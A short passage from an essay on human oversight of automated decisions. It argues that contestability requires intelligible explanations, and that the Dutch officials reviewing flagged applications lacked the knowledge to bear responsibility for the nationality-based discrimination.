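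To contest the decision, the parent has to know what the accusation is. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in another case about credit scoring, that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data affected the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. Letting people contest decisions is therefore a good reason to have a human reviewer, but it is also a reason to explain the decision to both the applicant and the reviewer.

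Another possible purpose of oversight is to make somebody responsible for a decision. But Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have the necessary power, knowledge and self-control. The Dutch officials could approve a flagged application, but they did not know that the applicant's nationality had contributed to the flag. Much of the responsibility for that discrimination belongs to the people who built the model, decided to use it, and chose what the officials would see.
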